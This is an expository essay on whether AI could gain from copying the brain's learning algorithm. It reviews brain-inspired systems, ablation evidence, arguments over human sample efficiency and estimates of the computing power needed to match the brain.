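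No existing account of the cortex's learning algorithm reproduces what the cortex does. Backpropagation can train artificial networks to see and to use language, but neurons can't carry it out in its standard form. Networks trained with more biologically plausible rules have learned much simpler things, and they usually have little of the cortex's layered wiring. Nobody has shown that any of these rules could train such a network to speak fluently using the experience a child receives from birth. Many different learning rules also produce edge detectors like those in V1 when they process natural images, so we can't tell even from the rewired ferrets which rule their cortex used. An engineer trying to copy the cortex's learning algorithm today would have to choose among several candidates, all of which may be wrong.

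## What have engineers obtained from brain-derived algorithms?

Engineers have borrowed ideas from the brain for decades, even though neuroscientists haven't agreed on how it learns. But a program's success doesn't show that the borrowed part caused it, because every working system also contains many parts that came from elsewhere. The best evidence comes from ablations, experiments in which engineers remove or replace one part of a system and measure the effect.

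### Convolutional networks and the visual cortex

In 1980 the engineer Kunihiko Fukushima published the neocognitron, a program based on Hubel and Wiesel's recordings from cats. Some of its units detected a small pattern, such as an edge, in one patch of the image. Others responded if any of several neighbouring units had detected the pattern, so a small shift in the image had little effect on their output. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar network with backpropagation to read handwritten digits.

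Convolutional networks became practical because they use the same weights for every patch of the image, so an edge detector learned in one corner works everywhere. Suppose an image has 100 × 100 pixels, and each pixel has a unit that takes input from the 25 pixels around it. Sharing weights reduces the number the layer needs from 250,000 to 25.

The visual cortex inspired convolutional networks but lacks this feature, which is one of their most useful. In Hubel and Wiesel's first study, the area of vision that a neuron responded to ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across, and its shape varied from cell to cell. They later found that these areas grow larger away from the centre of gaze.

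Convolutional neural networks became dominant in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered one in a contest to label photographs. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The basic design was more than 20 years old by then, but the team had over a million labelled photographs and much faster chips.

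In 2020 Google researchers effectively tested whether convolution was necessary. Their vision transformer cut each picture into patches and learned how the patches relate. When they trained it on about 1.3 million pictures, it did worse than comparable convolutional networks. After training on about 300 million, it scored 88.6% on the same kind of photographs, slightly better than a large convolutional network's 87.5%. The structure borrowed from the visual cortex therefore reduces the amount of training data a network needs, but a network with enough data can perform as well without it.

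### TD-Gammon

Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon in the early 1990s. The program estimated its chance of winning from any backgammon position and chose the legal move that led to the best estimate. It learned by playing against itself, using TD learning to correct its estimates.

An early version of TD-Gammon, given only the rules and the positions of the pieces, played about as well as Tesauro's previous program, which had learned from expert moves. He then added hand-designed descriptions of the board and a short search of future moves. After 1.5 million practice games, TD-Gammon lost to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point over 40 games. Experts changed some of their standard opening moves after studying its play.

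An experiment by Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair suggests that TD-Gammon does not prove that Sutton's biological intuition was a blueprint for machine intelligence, though Ruby Balcombe treats it as proof in a blog post on the history of reinforcement learning. Pollack and Blair kept the same kind of network but replaced TD learning with random changes. Whenever a slightly altered network beat the current champion, they moved the champion's weights a little towards the winner's. After 100,000 rounds, the champion won about four games in ten against a standard test program.

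Tesauro replied that this network was much weaker than TD-Gammon, so TD learning probably did matter for reaching expert level. But backgammon itself also helped. The dice push players into a wide variety of positions even if they always choose the move they think is best, and games eventually end even between bad players. Similar programs for chess and Go were much less successful in the 1990s.

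### DeepMind's Atari player and experience replay

In 2015 DeepMind published a program called the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned 49 Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. It combined a convolutional network with a form of TD learning that estimates the value of each possible action:

error = reward + γ × (value of the best next action) − value of the action taken

DQN reached at least 75% of a professional games tester's score on 29 of the 49 games. It scored nothing on *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player must make a long series of correct moves before earning any points.

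Earlier attempts to combine TD learning with large networks had often been unstable. One reason is that successive moments in a game are very similar, and training on many similar examples in a row can overwrite what a network learned in other situations. DQN avoided this with experience replay. It stored its last million experiences and trained on small random batches of them, which also let it use each experience several times.

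A second safeguard was a frozen copy of the network, which the program used to calculate the value of the next action and updated only occasionally. Without it, each correction also shifts the target that the network is trying to reach. DeepMind trained versions of the program with and without each part, and reported these scores:

| Game | Full program | No replay | No frozen copy | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
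| *Breakout* | 316.8 | 10.2 | 240.7 | 3.2 |
| *Enduro* | 1,006.3 | 141.9 | 831.4 | 29.1 |
| *River Raid* | 7,446.6 | 2,867.7 | 4,102.8 | 1,453.0 |
| *Seaquest* | 2,894.4 | 1,003.0 | 822.6 | 275.8 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,088.9 | 373.2 | 826.3 | 302.0 |

Removing replay cut the score by more than 60% in all five games and by 97% in *Breakout*. This is unusually clear evidence that one component caused much of a system's success.

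It is less clear that engineers took experience replay from the brain. Hassabis and colleagues credited it to theories about how the hippocampus trains the cortex, but the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had introduced it by 1992 as a way to reuse experience that was hard to collect. The best-known recordings of replay in sleeping rats date from 1994.

Rats replay a route in order, whereas DQN deliberately mixed up the order because the network needed varied experience. Replay was one way to supply that variety. In 2016 DeepMind obtained better results without replay by running 16 learners at once, each in its own copy of the game. The learners were in different situations at any moment, so their combined experience was varied enough.

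### AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. In a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

Its network takes a position and estimates who will win and which moves look promising. A search procedure uses these estimates to explore possible continuations, and the moves it selects are usually better than the network's first guess. Training then adjusts the network to predict the moves the search selected and the final result of the game.

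AlphaZero, one of the most famous successes of reinforcement learning, therefore learned from rewards and used a convolutional network. But it didn't need TD learning in the usual sense, the method best supported by the dopamine recordings. It corrected its estimate of every position's value using the game's final result, not the estimated value of the next position.

The search was far more important. DeepMind measured its effect in AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program that learned Go in much the same way. The full program had an Elo rating of 5,185, while the network alone, choosing moves without search, had a rating of 3,055. Elo predicts results from differences in rating, and at that gap the network would win about five games in a million against the full program. People also look ahead in games, but the search method came from computer Go, not from brain recordings.

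### Vicarious and the CAPTCHA

Engineers at the company Vicarious followed the brain more closely when they built a vision program called the Recursive Cortical Network. It could read CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites used to keep out automated programs.

In *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense*, George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli (2020) chose what to copy by looking for features of the brain that matched a regularity in the world and also made learning or inference more efficient. For example, part of the visual cortex processes outlines somewhat separately from surfaces. Knowing an object's shape independently of its appearance helps people recognise a chair made of ice the first time they see one. Their program therefore stores outlines and surfaces separately.

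Other features helped with crowded letters. The program makes neighbouring parts of an outline constrain one another, as sideways connections in the cortex are thought to do, which favours lines that continue smoothly. It also sends information back from whole letters to their parts. If an "m" accounts for three strokes, those strokes no longer count as evidence for an "n" in the same place.

In 2017 Vicarious reported the following results:

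| CAPTCHA system | Strings read correctly |
|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA | 66.6% |
| BotDetect | 64.4% |
| Yahoo | 57.4% |
| PayPal | 57.1% |

Security researchers consider a type of CAPTCHA broken if a program can solve 1% of its puzzles. Conventional networks could already do better with enough examples, and Google researchers had reported 99.8% accuracy on the hardest category of reCAPTCHA. But Vicarious's program learned from a handful of clean examples of each letter, while the conventional network the company used for comparison needed about 50,000 times as much training data. That network also depended heavily on the letter spacing in its training data. Adding 15% more space between letters reduced its accuracy to 38.4%, and adding 25% reduced it to 7%.

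This is some of the best evidence that a closer copy can learn from less data. It doesn't show how much each biological feature contributed, because George and colleagues developed seven of them together. They do report that the program worked better when it processed outlines and surfaces in an order inspired by the brain. Much of the rest of the program, including the method for passing information between its parts, came from existing work on probability.

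The assumptions that made letters easy to learn also limited the program. They were about shapes, so it couldn't apply them to chess or translation. George and colleagues expected that general intelligence would need similar assumptions suited to the full range of human tasks. In 2020 they called deep learning "incredibly narrow" and compared each trained network to an animal adapted to one niche. That was a fair description of many systems at the time, but language models have since become far more general without the architecture George and colleagues recommended.

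### Monty and the cortical column

The Thousand Brains Project, a nonprofit that grew out of Jeff Hawkins's company Numenta, builds software called Monty on Mountcastle's idea of a repeated cortical module. Each of Monty's learning modules is a rough model of a cortical column:

1. A sensor, such as a simulated fingertip or a small patch of camera image, moves over an object.
2. The module stores what it senses together with the sensor's position relative to the object.
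3. When it meets an object later, it compares the new sequence of features and positions with each object in memory.
4. Several modules can share their conclusions and settle on one answer faster.

The project's main tests use detailed computer models of 77 household objects, such as mugs and tools. Monty identifies the object correctly about 90% of the time, though this varies with noise and whether the object is in an unfamiliar orientation. It also estimates the orientation. In a 2025 comparison, Monty learned from fewer views and with far less computation than a vision transformer. It could also learn objects one after another without forgetting earlier ones, which is hard for ordinary neural networks.

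Part of this advantage comes from what the programmers supply. They give Monty its sensor's location in three-dimensional space, and their code extracts properties such as the curve of a surface before learning begins. A network that starts with pixels has to learn to extract such information. The results support storing features by location, but they aren't strong evidence that cortical columns do so. Recognising a mug is also much easier than understanding what someone might do with it.

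### How far predictive coding has scaled

Predictive coding is a good test of whether a learning rule closer to biology can compete with backpropagation, because engineers can train the same network with either. In a 2024 benchmark by Luca Pinchetti and colleagues, both methods scored just over 89% with a five-layer convolutional network on a standard set of small pictures in ten categories.

Adding layers generally improved networks trained with backpropagation but made those trained with predictive coding worse. While a predictive coding network was settling, most of the error stayed near the output, so the layers near the input received very little of it and barely learned.

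In 2025 Francesco Innocenti and colleagues largely solved this for one kind of network by rescaling the signals between layers according to the network's size and depth. They trained networks with up to 128 layers and got results competitive with other methods, but only on simple tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. Earlier, Pinchetti and others had trained a small language model with a version of predictive coding, and it performed almost as well as one trained with backpropagation.

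These results show that depth alone no longer rules out predictive coding, but they don't show an advantage large enough for engineers to switch to it. Predictive coding is also usually slower on ordinary chips. Leading language models are far larger than any of these networks, and nobody knows whether predictive coding would still work at that size.

### The planner from Graz

A group at Graz University of Technology took its ideas from the hippocampus. Stöckl, Yang and Maass (2024), in *Local prediction-learning in high-dimensional spaces enables neural networks to plan*, described a program that explores an environment and learns a map of it. The program turns every situation and every action into a list of numbers, then adjusts the lists so that this equation is roughly true:

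present situation + action = next situation

Once the program has learned the map, it plans mostly by choosing actions that point towards the goal. Suppose each situation is a list of two numbers, the present situation is (2, 1) and the goal is (5, 1). The goal is (3, 0) away. If one action adds (1, 0) and another adds (0, 1), the program chooses the first because it points towards the goal. The same method works for non-spatial problems, as long as the map places related situations in useful positions.

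Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) added randomness in *Neural sampling from cognitive maps enables goal-directed imagination and planning*, so that the program can generate possible steps and keep those that lead towards the goal. About 1,000 numbers per situation were enough for their tasks. Graz University of Technology (2026) lists three ideas the team took from the brain: maps of abstract relations, random generation of possible futures, and plans made of reusable parts.

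The team tested the program on navigating in two dimensions and in an abstract space with more dimensions, and on assembling or taking apart a silhouette made of blocks. It could respond to changed situations without retraining. The 2024 version planned "almost as well as the best offline planning algorithms from AI". Standard algorithms are certain to find the shortest route if they have the complete map, so the brain-inspired method is attractive mainly because it learns its own map and plans with little computation.

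The program also avoids the hardest part of copying the cortex, which is deep credit assignment. Only one layer of connections separates each input from its place on the map, so the program can learn with simple local rules. The researchers don't present it as a rival to language models, and Wolfgang Maass, who led the work, said it was at a relatively early stage.

### What language models do without recent neuroscience

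Language models can do things far beyond the abilities of any closer copy of the brain. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. By late 2026, systems based on LLMs had proved major theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

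Most of these systems descend from the transformer, a network that Google researchers designed for translation in 2017. Its central operation, called attention, determines how much each word should draw on the others. In the sentence "The trophy didn't fit in the case because it was too big", the network needs to connect "it" with "trophy". It calculates a score for each earlier word and turns the scores into weights:

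weight of a word = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all the words

If three words have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network combines information from the three words in those proportions and repeats this in many layers. Backpropagation trains the connections that produce the scores.

Attention in transformers takes its name from psychology but only loosely resembles human attention. A transformer can use an exact record of thousands of earlier words, while a person relies on imperfect memory. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* calls transformers strikingly unlike brains because they lack internal dynamics and a sense of time.

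The clearest remaining connection to the brain is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for answers that people prefer or that a computer can check, such as a correct proof or a working program. Early versions of this training often used a second network to estimate value and calculated temporal-difference (TD) errors from its estimates.

In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced a method that removes the second network. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the method compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If one answer out of four is correct and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25. The error is then +0.75 for the correct answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. The method then adjusts these errors for how much the rewards vary.

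This is still a reward prediction error, but it is closer to the Rescorla-Wagner rule than to TD learning, because it treats the whole answer as one event. DeepSeek used it to train a model that was very good at mathematics, so a language model can learn to reason well without TD learning, the algorithm that dopamine neurons appear to carry out.

### The bitter lesson

Sutton, who helped to invent TD learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers had tried to build in their own understanding of the problem. This helped at first, but simpler methods based on search and learning did better as computers became faster.

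Sutton's essay, often used against brain-inspired AI, applies to some kinds more than others. Vicarious built assumptions about outlines and surfaces into its program, which is the sort of thing Sutton warned against. A general learning rule copied from the brain would be different, because it could use more computation and data as they became available. Sutton thought researchers should build in methods for discovering knowledge, not the knowledge itself, and Cannell's universal learning machine would fit that advice well.

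Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, distinguishes two readings of Sutton's essay. The hard reading is that scale is all anyone needs, while the soft reading is only that methods relying on computation have historically beaten methods relying on human knowledge. She argues that language models don't clearly support either, because they learn from text full of human knowledge. Sutton said in 2025 that these models use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge".

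Rogers points out that a game can generate unlimited correct information from its rules, but language can't. A model can write more examples of what a summary looks like, but it can't invent the facts that belong in one. Her objection is persuasive for facts about the world but weaker for mathematics and programming, where a proof checker or a test can check whether an attempt succeeded. Training in those areas can come closer to self-play, although the model first learned the subject from human text.

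The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected on different grounds soon after the essay appeared, arguing that human ingenuity in AI had moved into the design of the networks. With convolution, for example, people built in the fact that an object remains the same when it moves across an image. The vision transformer later showed that a network can learn this with enough data, which supports Sutton's argument. But few tasks have 300 million labelled examples, so Brooks's point still matters when data is limited.

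### What passes between neuroscience and AI

In *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (The Transmitter, 2026), Renato Duarte, a neuroscientist at the University of Coimbra, used citations to study the exchange between the two fields. He found that the connection is real and growing, but narrow. Neuroscience takes mostly tools from AI, and much of what AI takes from neuroscience is classical concepts. Duarte concludes that AI's recent achievements owe neuroscience "surprisingly little" in how they work.

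AI has given neuroscientists tools for studying the brain. David Sussillo helped develop a program that uses a neural network to find the underlying pattern in noisy recordings of brain cells, even from a single attempt at a movement. He has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs while also holding a post at Stanford, and he discusses how the two fields have diverged in The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026). Mineault's *The Future of the Brain, past and present* (2026) also credits advances in AI with giving neuroscientists better tools and models.

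Citations are an imperfect measure of influence because they may miss the most successful borrowed ideas. A programmer who trains a neural network today has no reason to cite McCulloch and Pitts. One of two commentaries summarised on The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* page suggests instead tracing the people who carried ideas between neuroscience and AI. Sutton studied psychology before computer science, Hinton's first degree was in experimental psychology, and Hassabis wrote a doctoral thesis on memory and imagination. The other commentary argues that the growing number of AI papers inspired by neuroscience shows substantial influence, and that many design choices in current AI parallel supposed properties of the brain.

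Similarities between AI and the brain aren't necessarily borrowed, since engineers and evolution can arrive at similar solutions separately. But engineers did take earlier ideas from the brain. The National Academies' *Exploring the Bidirectional Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience* (2024) traces this borrowing from Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network of the 1950s, to convolutional networks. Language models are still neural networks, and developers still train them with rewards. The choice to imitate a network of neurons was important because for decades many researchers preferred programs made of explicit rules.

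This history is good evidence that broad ideas from the brain can be very valuable, but weaker evidence that copying more of the brain will produce more capable software. Engineers left out spikes and dendrites, trained their networks with backpropagation, and applied the same weights to every patch of an image. These departures from biology often improved results or made the programs practical to run.

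However, comparing language models with closer copies of the brain isn't a fair test of the algorithms. Companies have spent enormous sums on language models, while small groups developed Monty and the Graz planner. Convolutional networks also looked like a specialised tool for many years before 2012. A better test would train two large language models on the same text with similar computing power, one using backpropagation and the other a more brain-like rule. The brain-like rule might need special hardware to be affordable, because ordinary chips are poorly suited to the repeated settling that predictive coding requires.

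## Does human learning from little data show that the brain has a better algorithm?

A 12-year-old has heard roughly 100 million words. According to *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), Meta trained its language model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Some later models have used up to 40 trillion. If a token counts as a word, these models were trained on 150,000 to 400,000 times as many words as the child has heard.

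Other skills show a similar gap. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, while Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a human driver. A person can become competitive at the strategy game StarCraft II in less than a year, but DeepMind's AlphaStar learned from about 18 years' worth of recorded human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 13,300 years.

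People can learn from little data, and many conclude that the brain must have a better learning algorithm. If it does, a copy of the algorithm should share the brain's sample efficiency, meaning how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. But copying the algorithm would bring much less of this advantage if people learn quickly mainly because they already know a lot or because their brains are so large.

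*Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in June 2026, attributes most of people's advantage in learning from little data to prior knowledge, planning, replay and the brain's size. People bring years of experience to each new task. They probably plan with a learned model of the world, and they may learn more from an event by replaying it. The brain also has about 150 trillion connections, perhaps 15 times the rumoured number of weights in Claude Mythos, one of the largest AI models.

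Planning and replay are themselves algorithms, so the essay doesn't deny that the brain's procedures matter. It claims that engineers already have a rough idea of the missing ones, and that using them will usually take more computing power.

### A video game without familiar cues

The essay's main evidence about prior knowledge comes from *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018). The researchers built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and monsters, picks up a key and reaches a door. They then made versions that looked different but had the same layout and rules. A different group of 120 people played each version, and nobody told them the goal.

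| Change to the game's appearance | Average time to finish (minutes) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 |
| Plain blocks replace the objects | 4.3 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 |
| Pictures mislead, such as coins and ice cream for dangers | 6.1 |
| Platforms and ladders also all look different from one another | 7.6 |
| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 |
| All these kinds of cue are hidden together | 20 |

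In the hardest of these versions, players died 40 times on average, compared with 3.3 times in the original, and their movements looked almost random. Many gave up, even though the researchers raised the pay, so the average may understate the difficulty.

Prior knowledge clearly mattered in the experiment, but it explains only part of the gap. Dubey and colleagues also tested people and a learning program on a smaller game. People needed about 3,000 actions to finish the normal version and about 6,500 to finish one with unfamiliar pictures. The program needed about 4 million for either version. Changing the pictures reduced the human advantage from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold.

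That smaller test hid only some of the cues, and players still knew that objects fall and that the left arrow key moves a character left. When Dubey and colleagues also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys in the larger game, they struggled to finish it, despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times. Every adult has some prior knowledge, so the experiment can't measure how fast the brain's algorithm would learn without any.

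Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. In another small game, people went straight to a princess, which ended the game, and missed rewards hidden elsewhere. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### Byrnes's objections

Much of what people know before they start a task comes from earlier learning. A fairer comparison would therefore test how quickly a program learns something new after a human lifetime of experience.

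Byrnes proposes this comparison in his replies to the essay. He agrees it's unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of driving practice with all of Waymo's data. But he says no existing general learning algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then learn to drive as well as a person in 30 hours. He thinks that if one could, somebody would have used it, because that would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

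The essayist partly blames hardware for this. Tesla's onboard computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, so its driving network must have thousands of times fewer weights than the brain has connections. The essayist gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing program could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That would be impressive, but two years is still far more than 30 hours. A small onboard computer also doesn't explain why nobody has demonstrated human-like learning in a data centre.

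The two also disagree about the senses. A child hears words while seeing, touching and moving, and the essay estimates that by age 12 the eyes have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as the largest text collections contain. Byrnes answers that people who were born blind or are deafblind are as intelligent and competent as anyone else, except where the missing sense is directly relevant. He thinks vision supplies more than 99% of sensory data, so the volume of visual data can't be what makes people intelligent.

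This is a strong objection to counting bits, but children may still benefit from the kind of experience they have. Even a blind child can pick up a cup, drop it and find out what happens, which a model trained only on text can't do.

Byrnes's third objection is that imagined experience should count as experience, because a person who imagines a chess game has to stop paying attention to other things. AlphaZero played about 40 million training games against itself. Even if it had needed only 100 of them to learn the rules and could have imagined the rest, Byrnes would count all 40 million. At one minute per game, 40 million games would take a person 76 years without a break.

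Another reader suggested that the brain might run much faster simulations unconsciously, which Byrnes finds implausible. Hippocampal replay shows that brains can replay a route in a fraction of a second, but not that they do this on a scale close to AlphaZero's. Whether to count imagined games depends on the purpose. An engineer whose robot breaks easily cares only about real attempts, but someone comparing the brain's algorithm with AlphaZero's should count imagined games as well as real ones.

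### Patel's "data black hole"

Patel (2026) argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (first published as *The sample efficiency black hole*) that AI companies have improved their models mainly with more and better data. Hundreds of experts may write examples and marking schemes for a single skill. A student might try a textbook problem once or twice, while a model may attempt it hundreds or thousands of times during reinforcement learning.

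Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, rejects the idea that evolution gave people the equivalent of a trained model. The human genome's roughly 3 billion letters fit into about 750 megabytes, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. He thinks evolution more likely found good settings for learning and good reward signals. If he is right, people who want to copy the brain should look for those settings and signals.

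He also doubts that size explains the gap. Larger models do learn more from the same data, but a standard formula for language models limits the benefit:

prediction error = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to past results. The 2022 study behind the formula, known as Chinchilla, found that a is about 0.34 and b about 0.28. The saving from an infinitely large model follows in four steps:

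1. If a developer divides a fixed computing budget in the best way between size and data, the size term A/Nᵃ is b/a, or about 0.82, times the data term B/Dᵇ.
2. An infinitely large model reduces the size term to zero.
3. The data term can then grow to 1.82 times its old value without increasing the total error.
4. The model therefore needs 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data.

Patel rounds this to ten. If a child really uses 150,000 times less language, an 8.5-fold saving still leaves a gap of more than 17,000-fold.

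Critics reply that the formula measures how well a model predicts the next token, which people do worse than language models. A small improvement in prediction might also produce a large improvement in some skill, so a bigger model could reduce the data needed for that skill by more than the formula implies. Both points are good reasons not to treat 8.5 as a limit on every kind of learning. But they don't show that making models bigger would close the gap, and nobody has tested the formula on anything close to an infinitely large model.

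Patel's other argument is about learning after a general education. A programmer doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language, but he says even a fully trained model needs that sort of help. He gives no measurements for this comparison. The LessWrong essay points out that a leading model can often pick up a new notation from one example in its prompt. But the model's weights don't change in the process, whereas a person who learns a notation can still remember it a month later.

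### Two hours of Atari

Video games allow a more controlled test. In the Atari 100k benchmark, a program gets about two hours of play on each of 26 games, whereas DeepMind's DQN had about 38 days per game.

One of the best results comes from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*. Their program combines several of the methods that the LessWrong essay emphasises:

1. One network turns the screen into a compact list of numbers.
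2. A second network predicts how each action would change that list and what reward would follow.
3. Before moving, the program searches through imagined sequences of actions.
4. It stores past experience and later recalculates what that experience implies, using its improved model.

The benchmark gives a score of 0 for random play and 1 for a professional games tester:

score = (program's points − random points) / (human points − random points)

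EfficientZero V2 had a mean score of 2.43 and a median of 1.29, and it beat the human on 15 of the 26 games. Its individual results varied enormously:

| Game | Human points | EfficientZero V2 points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Breakout* | 30.5 | 400.1 | 13.8 |
| *Asterix* | 8,503 | 61,810 | 7.4 |
| *Pong* | 14.6 | 20.8 | 1.2 |
| *Alien* | 7,128 | 1,558 | 0.19 |
| *Seaquest* | 42,055 | 1,974 | 0.05 |
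| *Private Eye* | 69,571 | 100 | 0.001 |

*Breakout* alone contributes more than a fifth of the mean, so the median is a better summary. The median is still above human level, even though the program started each game with an untrained network and the professional had a lifetime of experience. Deep learning can therefore learn some things from very little data.

The program fails mostly in games where a player must explore a large area or perform a long series of actions before earning a reward. Human prior knowledge should help most in these games, which supports the essay's explanation. But the games might also require a kind of exploration that current algorithms lack, and the scores alone don't show which explanation is correct.

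EfficientZero V2 still held the record in July 2025, according to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025). Later programs have scored poorly in some of the same games. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) reports a mean score of 1.57 but a median of 0.71 for a program that also learns a model of each game. *NASDAQ* (2026) compares five other programs, the best of which scored 1,183 points in *Alien*, about a sixth of the human total.

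In November 2026, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox came close to human level without planning through a learned model (*Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*). They started with an existing program that scored 0.84, averaged over the middle half of the results. Making its network about five times larger reduced the score to 0.72. Training five separate networks and averaging their estimates of value raised it to 0.96.

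So in this case, just adding weights made learning worse, while organising them differently helped. The better score also took about eight times as much computation as the original program, which fits the essay's claim that engineers usually need more computation to improve sample efficiency.

Both programs learn one game at a time. A teenager who has learned 25 games probably needs much less time to learn the next one, and the benchmark doesn't measure that ability.

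### Language models trained on a child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge directly tests the comparison with children. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. Since 2025, they may train on each word up to about ten times, according to *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025).

A common grammar test, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared results from several years of the challenge and related studies. The best model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score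 close to 90%.

Models can therefore learn most basic grammar from about as many words as a child encounters. They must mainly learn other things from the trillions of extra words, including a knowledge of law, medicine and programming that no child has. Comparing word counts alone exaggerates the gap between children and models because they end up with different abilities.

But child-scale models do much worse on harder grammar. To turn "The boy who is smiling can swim" into a question, a child has to move "can" rather than the first helping verb, "is", so the right rule depends on the sentence's structure and not just its word order. Models that Bazin and colleagues reviewed were hardly better than chance at forming questions, and increasing the training text from 10 million to 50 million words didn't help. Children seem to reach adult-like grammar by about age five, after hearing roughly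 50 million words.

The latest entries haven't closed the gap. The best English grammar score in the 2026 multilingual category was 80.75% when *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) appeared. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports the top result in the 100-million-word category on a test of basic world knowledge, 59.54%, where guessing scores 50%.

The shortfall has several possible explanations. Children may have innate biases that suit language, as Noam Chomsky argued, or learn from touch, movement and conversation as well as words. They may also have a better algorithm. Bazin and colleagues found that training models on speech addressed to children gave no consistent advantage over other text, which they interpret as a sign that models and children learn differently. Their review doesn't show that children need an innate grammar.

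The challenge's results also weaken the argument that language models match human sample efficiency when they learn from a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues found that models trained on so little text couldn't reliably learn from prompts. They cite earlier research in which the necessary circuits appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or 25 to 50 times the challenge's limit. A large model can learn quickly from a prompt, but only after training on far more language than any child hears.

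Human learning is therefore reasonable evidence that better algorithms exist, especially for learning many different things in one lifetime. It doesn't show how much of the human advantage comes from one undiscovered algorithm, and the Atari results suggest that known methods can close much of the gap on narrow tasks.

### Could one graphics card be enough?

A better algorithm might need less data but more computation, so sample efficiency doesn't determine what hardware a copied algorithm would need. The best-known attempt to estimate the brain's computing power is Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* His main method multiplies three quantities:

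| Quantity | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Connections in the brain | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Signals through each connection per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Arithmetic operations needed to imitate each signal's effect | 1 | 100 |
| **Total operations per second** | **10¹³** | **10¹⁷** |

Carlsmith compared this range with estimates based on other evidence, including the computing needed to match the retina and the physical limits set by the brain's energy use. He concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and put the chance that it would take more than 10²¹ at less than 10%.

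In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes guesses that a human-level system running at human speed would need "something like one consumer gaming GPU", even for training from scratch. A GPU is a graphics card, and most AI programs run on chips of this type. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, performs about 10¹⁴ standard operations per second, and several times more at lower precision.

Suppose a copied algorithm does as many operations as the brain and needs 18 years of experience, or about 5.7 × 10⁸ seconds. If the card always runs at 10¹⁴ operations per second, the requirements are:

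| Operations per second of experience | Cards needed to run at human speed | Time to train on one card |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 0.1 | 1.8 years |
| 10¹⁴ | 1 | 18 years |
| 10¹⁵ | 10 | 180 years |
| 10¹⁷ | 1,000 | 18,000 years |

Byrnes's guess is plausible if the true figure is near the bottom of Carlsmith's range. At 10¹⁵, one card would be much too slow, but 180 cards could finish the training in a year if the work divided perfectly among them.

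Byrnes also expects training to take 1,000 times less computation than developers used for language models in 2022. Google's PaLM, one of the largest of that year, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. One card could do a thousandth of that in about nine and a half months. But spread over 18 years of experience, that much computation comes to 4.4 × 10¹² operations per second, less than half of Carlsmith's lowest figure. The copied algorithm would have to use fewer operations per second than Carlsmith estimates or learn from less than 18 years of experience.

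Memory is another obstacle. Storing one byte for each of the brain's 150 trillion connections would take 150 terabytes, and the card has 32 gigabytes. Byrnes's guess can therefore be right only if most connections don't need their own stored number. That would be possible if many of them duplicate one another or do work that software can do more simply. He bases the guess mainly on his views about what the brain computes, not on human sample efficiency, and *Foom & Doom 1* doesn't defend it in detail.

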